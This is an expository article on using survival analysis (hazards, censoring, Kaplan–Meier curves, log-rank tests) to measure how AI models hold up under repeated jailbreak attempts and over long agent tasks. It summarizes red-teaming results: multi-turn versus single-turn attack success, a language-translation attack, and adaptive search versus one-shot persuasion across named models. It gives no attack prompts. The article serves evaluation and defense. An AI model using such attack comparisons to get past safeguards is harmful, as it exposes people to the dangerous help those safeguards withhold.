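# Survival analysis and time-to-failure methods for AI robustness claims

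## What survival analysis measures that a pass rate does not

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long something lasts before a given event happens to it. Actuaries and medical researchers developed it to study deaths and relapses. Engineers use much the same mathematics to study machine breakdowns, and call it reliability analysis. AI researchers now also apply survival analysis to robustness, meaning how well an AI system keeps to its intended behavior under attack or over long tasks. The event may be a chatbot's first harmful answer or an agent's first wrong step in a task.

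Testers usually report robustness as a pass rate, the share of a fixed set of trials in which the system held, or as a failure rate, the share in which it did not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading AI models, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models when attackers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. A break is an attack that gets past the model's safeguards. In reports from November 17 and 18, 2026, the chance was 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. (Gray Swan uses "hazard" to mean a danger; the word has a narrower meaning in survival analysis.) Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) compresses results further, with an index, launched on December 1, that combines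 five evaluations into one measure of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Such figures are fine for ranking models on a common test, but an attacker does not stop after one attempt. The published 1.4% is equally consistent with two very different results over repeated attempts. If every attempt on a request has an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker has better than even odds of at least one break by the 50th attempt and a 76% chance by the 100th. If the model instead always answers the same 1.4% of requests and always refuses the rest, the success rate after 100 attempts per request is still 1.4%.

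Cisco's tests show how much this can matter. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but attacks spread over several turns succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4. Eight of the 15 models in the study showed a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two kinds of test. Part of the gap comes from differences between the attacks themselves, so the two rates are not early and late points on a single curve. Three Amazon Nova models did better against the multi-turn attacks, which could not happen if Cisco had simply run the same attacks for longer, because a failure that has already occurred stays in the count.

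*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a similar problem in models' output probabilities. Two models can refuse the same request, and so score the same, while assigning quite different probabilities to continuations that turn harmful. Chatbots usually sample their replies at random, so a continuation that is unlikely to appear in one trial may well appear at least once in a hundred.

Engineers call this the difference between quality and reliability. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, defines quality as the fraction of units that meet their specification at the start of use. Quality is therefore a snapshot, while reliability is a "motion picture of the day-by-day operation."

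### The basic quantities

A survival analysis starts from an event and a clock. The event is the failure that the analyst wants to time. The clock is the unit in which exposure to that failure adds up: hours for a light bulb, perhaps attempts for a chatbot under attack. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which measures illicit assistance by AI agents, uses a clock that counts the attack strategies tried so far. Write T for the reading of the clock at the first failure. The survival function is the probability that no failure has occurred by point t:

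S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. The share of cases that have failed by t is 1 − S(t), so a failure rate after ten attempts equals 1 − S(10) and gives only one point on the curve.

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next point on the clock, given no failure so far:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

In *Helpful to a Fault*, for instance, it is the probability that a strategy breaks an agent that has resisted all the earlier ones. The condition matters because the denominator shrinks. If 50 of 1,000 prompts fail at the first attempt and 19 of the remaining 950 at the second, the hazard is 5% and then 2%. Multiplying the chances of getting through each attempt gives back the survival function:

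S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Here S(2) = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, which matches the 931 prompts on which no attempt has yet succeeded. The formula does not require the attempts to be independent, because each hazard is conditional on the earlier attempts having failed to break the system. Independence becomes relevant when someone applies a hazard estimated from observed attempts to attempts they did not observe.

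On a continuous clock the hazard becomes a rate per unit of time, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of failure times. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which holds for an instant and may change the next. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du = −ln S(t), and so S(t) = exp(−H(t))

When time is counted in attempts, the cumulative hazard can still be defined as H(t) = −ln S(t), which is close to the sum of the hazards at each attempt when these are small. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) suggest reading H(t) as the number of events expected per individual by time t if the event could repeat. H(t) can therefore exceed 1, unlike a probability.

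Median survival is the time by which half the cases have failed, where S(t) = 0.5. If time is counted in attempts, it is the first t at which S(t) is 0.5 or less. Clark and colleagues give the example of a trial of 164 patients who had had surgery for lung cancer. Of those who then received radiotherapy alone, 81.4% relapsed, against 69.2% of those who also received chemotherapy. These percentages don't measure how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The median was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments, so the typical remission lasted about 70% longer with chemotherapy.

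Last comes censoring, the feature that sets survival data apart. Observation often ends before the failure does or could occur, and then the analyst knows only that T exceeds some value. If C is the point at which observation stops, the data for each case are

min(T, C), with a note of which came first.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent's first "claim" as the event. A claim ends the episode, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. An agent that never claims is recorded as censored at step 20, which means that it had not failed by then, but the data don't show whether it would have gone 40 steps without claiming.

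Treating censored cases as permanent successes can badly overstate survival. In 1894 the American surgeon William Halsted published the records of his first 50 breast cancer patients, the earliest of whom he had operated on in 1889. Nineteen had died, which gives a crude survival rate of 62%, but he had followed many of the others for only a short time. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018) re-analyzed the records with the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses each patient's record for as long as it lasts. It estimated that only 41% survived more than three years, and few if any more than five.

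Standard methods for this correction assume that censoring is uninformative. According to Clark and colleagues, this means that a person who drops out at a given point should be as likely to have the event later as one who stays. Patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse violate this assumption, as does a tester who abandons a request because the model seems unlikely to comply.

### When the hazard is constant

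In the simplest case every attempt carries the same hazard h. The product formula then collapses to

S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

and the time to failure follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/h. The version for a continuous clock is the exponential distribution, S(t) = e^(−λt), with mean 1/λ. Its median is the half-life, ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ: in each such interval half of the remaining survivors fail, exactly as with radioactive atoms. The mean is easy to misread. At a hazard of 1% per attempt the mean time to failure is 100 attempts, but half of the cases have failed by attempt 69, and only 37% survive to attempt 100.

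A constant hazard also means that a system that has withstood a thousand attempts is exactly as likely to fail at the next one as a system that nobody has attacked. This is a strong assumption, and a convenient one, because it lets a single pass rate determine the whole survival curve. If 90% of prompts survive ten attempts, then 1 − h is the tenth root of 0.9, h is about 1.05%, and every later value of S(t) follows. Without some assumption about the hazard, the pass rate gives one point on the curve but doesn't determine the later ones.

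### Two systems with the same pass rate

Consider two imaginary systems. System A fails on the first attempt for 10% of prompts, and for the other 90% it never fails at all. System B has a constant hazard of 1.05% per attempt on every prompt. The share of prompts that have failed develops like this:

| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 66 | 10% | 50% |
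| 100 | 10% | 65% |
| 500 | 10% | 99.5% |

A tester who allows one attempt per prompt will rate B as nearly ten times safer than A. One who allows ten will rate them equally safe, and one who allows a hundred will rate A as much safer. All three are right, because the two survival curves cross and each tester has read them at a different point. B has a median survival of 66 attempts, but A has no median because its curve never falls to 50%.

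Dividing breaks by attempts hardly distinguishes a system that breaks early from one that breaks later. Suppose a tester takes 100 prompts and tries each up to ten times, stopping at the first break. System A yields 10 breaks in 910 attempts, or 1.10% per attempt. System B yields on average 10 breaks in about 954 attempts, or 1.05%. All of A's breaks come on the first attempt, while B's are spread over the ten, about one at each. A tester who records the attempt number of each break can start to build a survival curve without running any more attempts.

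The share of prompts on which A fails could still rise above 10% with more attempts. After the first attempt, the test consists of 90 prompts with nine attempts each, 810 in all, and none of them produced a failure. If A had a remaining hazard of 0.2% per attempt, a test of this size would still produce no failures after the first attempt about one time in five, but 26% of prompts would have failed by attempt 100. A survival curve is evidence only about the range of attempts observed, and any estimate beyond that range depends on a model of the hazard. A shows one way the hazard can fall, because the weak prompts fail early and leave the strong ones behind, an effect of what statisticians call frailty.

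Gray Swan's public attack competition of November 2026 shows how far real data can be from a constant hazard. Participants made 5.7 million attempts (here, messages to a model) and scored 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. If everyone's hazard were 2.8%, a newcomer would have even odds of a break within 25 messages. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any break, and those who did averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, so these totals alone do not establish how much participants differed in skill. The 2.8% is not a hazard in the statistical sense, because it includes repeat breaks by the same participants and NIST reserves the term for first failures. For systems that can fail, recover and fail again, engineers use the rate of occurrence of failures, which is closer to breaks per attempt.

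### Where the methods come from

The oldest survival curves are life tables, which list how many people in a starting group are still alive at each age. The astronomer Edmond Halley published one for Breslau in 1693 and used it to price annuities. *A new look at Halley's life table* (Bellhouse, 2011) describes it as arguably the first based on population data. Marine and life insurers adopted such methods in the nineteenth century to set rates.

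The modern treatment of censoring came out of both medicine and engineering. In the early 1950s, Paul Meier was working from a paper on the duration of cancer, while Edward Kaplan, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was studying how long vacuum tubes would last in undersea telephone cables. A journal editor had them merge their manuscripts, which by Kaplan's account took four years of correspondence. The merged paper, *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958), shows how to estimate a survival curve from partly censored data without assuming its shape. It also warns that the independence of lifetimes and losses "deserves careful scrutiny." *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (Cox, 1972) extended this work to comparing groups and to the effect of explanatory factors on the hazard.

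Reliability engineers, for their part, summarize a product by its mean time to failure and pay close attention to how its hazard changes with age. For many mechanical and electronic products the hazard traces what they call a bathtub curve. It is high at first and drops quickly as defective units fail, then stays level for most of the product's life, and climbs again as parts wear out. The Weibull distribution covers each of these phases with one extra parameter:

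S(t) = exp(−(t/α)ᵏ)

Here α sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. NIST's example is a fuel pump with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 8,000 hours. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of these pumps fail within five years. With the same scale and a constant hazard, 39% would fail.

Engineers who assume a constant hazard usually have some reason to think their equipment is on the flat part of the bathtub curve. The US Army Corps of Engineers' technical letter *ETL 1110-2-560* leaves aside early failures because equipment that comes up for major rehabilitation is normally past that stage. Nobody has comparable decades of field records for language models. An unchanged model does not wear out, but its hazard could still rise because attackers learn from their failures.

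A pass rate is enough if the system will face the same exposure in use as in the test. Deployed models usually face more attempts, longer tasks and more patient attackers than any evaluation can include. Whether survival methods then give a developer or a regulator more information than a pass rate depends on the event, the clock, the censoring and the hazard.

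## Defining the failure, the clock and the unit of observation

Before collecting data, an analyst has to define the failure, choose what the clock counts, and decide whether the unit of observation is a prompt, a conversation, a task or an attacker. Analysts who make these choices differently will get different survival curves for the same model.

### Choosing the event

The simplest event is a single harmful answer. It suits risks where one answer is enough to cause the harm, and a test can produce many such events with little effort. For attackers who need help with every stage of a long project, a better event is the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across most of a set of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks are much rarer, so a test may end with one or two events, or none. For everyday reliability, the event can be a wrong answer or a failed task. A wrong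 answer is easy to check but may do no harm. Users care more about failed tasks, but it is hard to tell exactly when a task failed.

Even a failure defined as a "harmful answer" needs a threshold for what counts as one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time when a second model had to judge the reply specific and convincing. One of the models had merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 replies.

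The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from an earlier benchmark and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the provider's policy. If a model answers the harmless requests immediately, its survival curve will drop steeply at the start for reasons unrelated to safety.

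With failed tasks the difficulty is to say when the failure happened. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use three terms from classical reliability engineering: a fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. In 95 failed runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible symptom was another 67% of the run. The same runs therefore fail early or late depending on which moment the analyst times. (A Claude model did the annotation, and rated its own confidence as medium or low for most of the runs.)

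Some runs end for reasons outside the agent. In 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. This is a failure for the user, but in a study of the agent's reasoning it is closer to censoring. The censoring may be informative, because something in the run set off the filter.

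### Failures that are not final

The methods in the previous section treat failure as an absorbing event, meaning that the first failure ends the run. This is appropriate for an answer that nobody can take back, such as working instructions for a weapon, but often not for agents, which can notice and repair a mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists how to define "survival" for long-running agents among its open questions.

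A multi-state model handles repair by letting a run move between three states: on track, in error, and failed. It has separate hazards for making an error, recovering from it, and failing because of it. If an agent has a 2% chance of an error at each step and never recovers, 36% of runs are still on track after 50 steps. If it immediately repairs a quarter of its errors, 47% of runs are still on track.

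Observed recovery rates depend on how old the error is. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, restarted six computer-using agents from their own failed runs, between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake. Without hints, the agents noticed that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of restarts. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of its restarts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%, but no agent recovered when restarted 25 steps after the mistake. By then, the mistake was no longer in the 20 screenshots each agent could see. A constant recovery hazard cannot represent this dependence on the error's age, so the analyst needs a second clock that starts at the error. These rates probably understate recovery in general, because the study used only mistakes that the agents had already failed to undo.

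Recurrent-event models cover failures that can happen again, such as repeated breaks by one attacker. The best known, the Andersen–Gill model, extends Cox's regression to all of a subject's events. It assumes that earlier events leave the later risk unchanged, which *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* calls "a very strong assumption." The assumption is plausible if every attempt starts a fresh conversation, but doubtful within a single conversation, because the harmful answer the model has just given remains in its context.

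### Choosing the clock

Each clock suits a different question.

| Clock | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Repeated tries at one request | An attempt may be one message or a whole automated search |
| Turns | Long conversations | Later turns depend on earlier ones |
| Tokens (pieces of text) | Comparing runs by volume of output | Long reasoning adds tokens without adding actions |
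| Agent running time | Agents that run continuously | Faster hardware changes it |
| Human task time | Comparing tasks of different size | Requires timing people on the same tasks |
| Expert hours | Skilled human attackers | Experts are few and differ in skill |
| Money | Attackers with a budget | Prices change |

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a harmful error at every action. Its median survival is then 69 actions, or about seven minutes at ten actions a minute. If its operator moves it to hardware that is twice as fast, the median falls to about three and a half minutes. The agent now looks half as reliable when measured by running time, but unchanged when measured by actions or finished tasks. An operator who has to staff an incident desk should use running time, because incidents per hour have doubled.

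Counting steps can also make a bad agent look better than it is. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. They describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague, sent its question to the wrong person, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. If the event is the end of the run, this agent survived for 98 actions, most of them useless. Human task time avoids this problem because an agent's wasted steps do not lengthen it.

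When attempts are the clock, two success rates are comparable only if they allow the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the second was judged on a single reply. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In their own test, asking Llama 2 the same unmodified questions 50 times at a very random setting gave a success rate of 83%, so any attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat that figure.

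Attacks that receive the same number of replies don't necessarily use the same effort. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 points when each was limited to five replies per request. The number of replies may explain only part of this reversal, because the change also cut one of the two attacks, which rewrites its prompts, from five parallel searches to one. That attack also makes extra calls to rewrite and assess its prompts. A clock based on money spent would include those calls, but a count of replies doesn't.

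### Choosing the unit

Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts on each of 20 prompts. If half of the prompts always fail and half never do, the 980 attempts after the first on each prompt add no information. Treating all 1,000 attempts as independent would give a failure rate of 50% with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 53%. Treating the 20 prompts as the units widens the interval to 27% to 73%.

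Most cases lie between this extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians use the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same prompt. The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by DEFF. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 attempts carry about as much information on the average failure rate as 169 independent attempts. With ρ = 0.5, they carry about as much as 39.

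*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for standard errors that account for clusters, such as repeated attempts on the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that these errors come out too small when there are few clusters and puts the usual minimum at about 50, well above the 20 prompts here. A tester with a fixed budget must choose between more prompts, which make the curve more precise, and more attempts per prompt, which extend the curve to higher attempt counts. If the claim concerns only those 20 prompts, repeated attempts are much more useful because they show how each prompt behaves.

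Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five replies sampled per prompt. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the report does not give enough information to calculate the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

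Kaur also argues that a hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as one trial. An independent repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed. For claims about determined attackers, the natural unit of observation is therefore the attacker or the whole campaign.

### Making the attacker part of the definition

A hazard depends on both the model and the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to state the criteria for success, the range of harmful goals, and the attacker's resources and access. Franco (2026) shows why in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 comparison of Claude models that was later extended to a newer model. Franco ran automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. In an adaptive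 search, an attacking model keeps revising its prompts based on the replies, whereas in one-shot persuasion it rewords the request once and gets no feedback.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered attacks only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, all attacks | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
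| One-shot persuasion, answered attacks only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

A single robustness number could not convey how much results depend on the type of attack. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look equally robust against search, but persuasion works two and a half times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Opus 4.8. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, success rates differ by a factor of less than two for search and about 18 for persuasion. Fixed disguises such as encoded text almost never worked on the two models they were tried on.

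The choice of clock also affects how search and persuasion compare against Fable 5.1. They do about equally well when the clock counts attacks, but persuasion is far quicker when it counts messages, because persuasion needs only one message.

Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attacks, and Franco concludes that its advantage under search comes largely from declining to engage. Whether that advantage counts depends on how the event is defined. If the event is a harmful answer reaching the attacker, an unanswered attack counts as survived, and the rows for all attacks are the right ones to use. The rows for answered attacks compare partly different requests, because the models did not leave the same ones unanswered, so they do not show that the models are equally robust on the same requests.

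The results for Fable 5.1 also come from a later round with a different attacking model, so Franco claims only the direction of the change from Fable 5, not its exact size. The ranking also depends on how many judges' votes are required for a success. Opus 4.8 ranks worst if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 ranks worst if three or more are required.

### How judge errors accumulate

Large tests rely on automated judges, usually language models, to decide whether a reply is harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. With one attempt per prompt, this hardly matters. Over repeated attempts, if the errors are independent, they create an apparent constant hazard of 1% per attempt on prompts the system always answers safely. The judge marks 10% of these prompts as failures after 10 attempts, 39% after 50 and 63% after 100. A system that really had this hazard would produce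 the same survival curve, so the error can't be detected from the curve's shape.

The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same false-alarm rate. If a tenth of the prompts had a rate of 10% and the others had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 10% of prompts would be wrongly recorded as failures. Missed failures matter less over many attempts, because a judge that misses one harmful reply may catch the next, whereas a single false alarm ends the run.

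Error rates of this size are realistic. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, which is 10 false alarms divided by all 270 human-labeled replies. Based on the paper's other numbers, only about 75 of those replies were safe, so the judge flagged roughly 13% of the safe ones. At that rate, the judge would wrongly record a failure for about three quarters of safe prompts within ten attempts.

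A loose judge can inflate the failure rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, checking for refusal phrases gave a failure rate of 100%, a stricter model judge gave 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that an attack that works by sampling many replies had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

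One check is to run the judge on replies known to be safe, in the same style and with the same number per prompt as in the real test. Any drop in the "survival curve" is then judge error. The check needs many replies, because even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would fail about 10% of safe prompts over 100 attempts. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 safe replies without a false positive, by the arithmetic Kaur applies to clean test results.

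The most direct remedy is to have a person read the first flagged reply to each prompt and let the run continue if it is a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly advises collecting several flagged replies instead of stopping at the first. If the run has already stopped at a false alarm, the analyst can treat it as censored there. This censoring may be informative, since false alarms may be more common on prompts where the model half complies.

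Where people can label only a sample, the analyst can correct the rate per attempt. If a judge catches a share TPR of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe ones, then

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, an observed failure rate of 2% per attempt implies a true rate of 1.1%. Under a constant hazard, this correction raises median survival from 35 attempts to 62. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates from a small labeled set and uses the same relation between observed and true rates to adjust the failure threshold that a model must meet.

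Each model and each type of attack needs its own labels. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Asking the same judge again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models grade answers to reasoning questions ten times each, and on the balanced half of their benchmark the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding other judges may not help either, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. A panel that reviews only flagged replies, like Franco's, cannot catch harmful replies that the first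 scorer missed, so people need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones too.

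## Estimating a survival curve when some runs never fail

A robustness test rarely yields a failure time for every prompt. Some prompts have not failed when the attempts run out, and the tester may abandon a few others before then. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses these records along with the observed failure times.

### A worked example with ten prompts

Suppose a tester tries each of ten prompts on a model up to ten times. The model first fails at attempt 1 on one prompt, at attempt 2 on two prompts and at attempt 5 on one. The tester stops early on three others without seeing a failure, two after attempt 3 and one after attempt 4. On the remaining three, the model has still not failed after attempt 10.

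The calculation for each attempt uses only the prompts still under test, called the risk set. If d of the n prompts in this set fail, the share that survives is 1 − d/n. The estimated survival curve at each attempt is the product of the shares up to and including that attempt.

| Attempt | At risk | Failures | Share that gets through | S(t) | Stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 | 0 |
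| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.525 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.525 | 3 (end of test) |

Stopping a run early leaves the curve unchanged but shrinks the risk set, so each later failure lowers the curve more. At attempt 5, one of the four prompts still running fails, and the curve drops by a quarter of its value. This is equivalent to assuming that the three abandoned prompts would have fared like the four that continued. Each prompt starts with a weight of 0.1. The abandoned prompts' combined weight of 0.3 is split equally among the other four, raising each to 0.175. The three that survive attempt 5 then have a combined weight of 0.525, which is the curve's new value.

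Counting the early stops as successes would give 6/10, or 0.60, which is too high, like Halsted's crude survival rate. Dropping them gives 3/7, or 0.43, which is too low because prompts that fail quickly always stay in the data, while those that would have lasted are more likely to be stopped before they fail. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* describes the remaining sample as one that over-represents short survival times.

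These errors can be much larger. Kaplan and Meier imagine a two-year test of 100 items, with another 1,000 items added at the start of the second year. In their first year of testing, 70 of the 100 and 750 of the 1,000 fail. Of the 30 items left in the smaller batch, 15 fail in their second year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of two-year survival is 12.7%. Dropping the 250 items that survived their only year of testing gives 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result," and counting them as two-year survivors gives 24%. An AI tester would face the same problem after adding a large batch of prompts with a low attempt limit to a small batch with a high one.

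The curve also ends at attempt 10. Because the last three prompts were still safe at that point, the estimate for any later attempt is undefined, except that it must lie between 0 and 0.525.

### Three small models under repeated attack

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) applied the method to jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a harmful request. Topol tested three small open models: Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The 60 prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each prompt to each model word for word, in a new conversation each time, until the model complied or had given ten acceptable replies.

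A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the replies on a five-level scale. A reply counted as a jailbreak if it fulfilled the request or supplied specific, usable steps towards it. Refusals, gibberish and encyclopedic background did not count. On 749 human-labelled cases from another dataset, the judge's verdict matched the human label in 76.5%, differed in 17.1% and was inconclusive in 6.4%.

In the table below, the numbers of failed prompts follow from Topol's survival estimates, and the intervals are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from those numbers.

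| Model | Failed by attempt 5 | Failed by attempt 10 | S(5) | S(10) | Interval for S(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.98 |

Phi-3 Mini did worst on misinformation, where S(10) was 0.20, compared with 0.50 for general harm and 0.75 for illegal activities. The other two models stayed at 0.80 or above in every category.

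False alarms accumulate over ten attempts per prompt, so a judge that disagrees with people in 17% of cases could ruin the experiment. That did not happen for Qwen, because the judge flagged only four of the more than 560 replies that Qwen must have given, and at most those four were false alarms. The judge may still have missed harmful replies, and its error rate on Phi-3 Mini's replies could be quite different.

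Phi-3 Mini failed on 26 of 60 prompts in the first five attempts, but on only five of the remaining 34 in the next five. Topol describes the early attempts as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests resetting the conversation during it. But every attempt already began in a fresh conversation, so earlier attempts could not have weakened the safeguards. The hazard more likely fell because the weaker prompts failed first. Topol also calls the hazards of the other two models largely constant, but Llama had only six failures, five of them in the first half of the test, and Qwen had four, which is too few to establish the shape of either hazard.

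### What the curve adds to the success rate

The attack success rates in the study were 52% for Phi-3 Mini, 10% for Llama and 7% for Qwen, and each model's S(10) is one minus its rate. This always happens when every run has the same limit, because runs then leave the risk set before the limit only by failing. The intermediate fractions cancel, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate at any attempt is the share of prompts that have not yet failed. A tester using Topol's design could therefore get the whole curve by counting the remaining prompts after each attempt.

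In such a study, the curve is therefore useful for showing how failures accumulate over attempts. For example, it shows that a test with five attempts would have caught 26 of Phi-3 Mini's 31 failures but only two of Qwen's four. A table of success rates at one, two, five and ten attempts would give the same information. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting something similar, failure rates across sampling budgets, alongside the record of each attempt. The estimator is needed only when runs have unequal limits, for instance because the tester pooled several studies or lost some runs partway.

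Survival methods also make it easy to report the wrong summary. Topol gives a "median time-to-jailbreak" of two attempts for Llama. Since Llama was still safe on 90% of prompts after ten attempts, this figure can only describe the six prompts that failed. The median for all 60 prompts was not reached within those ten attempts. Phi-3 Mini also has a reported median of two, but its survival curve was still at 0.57 after five attempts, so its true median lies between six and ten. The reported medians make the two models look equally robust, although Phi-3 Mini failed on five times as many prompts as Llama.

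Medical researchers write "not reached" in this situation. *Outcomes of First-Line PARP Inhibitor Therapy in Ovarian Cancer* followed 179 patients, of whom 39 had seen their disease progress by the cutoff date. The study gives no median, because the curve did not cross 50%, and instead lists survival without progression at fixed times, from 91% at six months to 60% at 30 months. (The raw share without progression was 78%, which is much higher than 60% because many patients had been followed for far less than 30 months.)

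The restricted mean survival time summarizes the curve in a single number even when there is no median. It is the average number of attempts survived up to a chosen limit, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. For the ten prompts in the worked example, it is 6.6 attempts out of a possible ten. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports it for agents over 20 steps, and *Helpful to a Fault* uses its complement, the area under the curve of jailbreaks found so far. Two restricted means are comparable only if they share a limit. Kaplan and Meier discuss the same idea and advise also reporting the estimated share of survivors at the limit.

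### Testing whether two curves differ

Analysts use the log-rank test to check whether two groups have the same chance of failing at every point in time. Each time a failure occurs, they calculate how many failures would be expected in each group if the risk were equal. If 40 of one model's prompts and 60 of another's are still at risk, the first model would be expected to account for 40% of the failures at that attempt. They then add up the expected failures across all attempts and compare the totals with the observed failures to get the test statistic.

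*The logrank test* (Bland and Altman, 2004) compares survival among 51 patients who each had one of two types of brain tumor. If both groups had the same risk of death, the expected deaths would be 22.48 in one group and 19.52 in the other. The observed deaths were 14 and 28. For each group, the analyst squares the difference between observed and expected deaths and divides by the expected number, then adds the two results. The total is 6.88, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

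In Topol's study, the statistic was 31.2 for Phi-3 Mini against Qwen and 24.9 for Phi-3 Mini against Llama. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. For Llama against Qwen, the statistic was 0.49, with a p-value of 0.48. Llama and Qwen had only ten failures in total, and the intervals in the table are wide enough to allow a considerable difference in either direction, so this result does not show that the two are equally robust.

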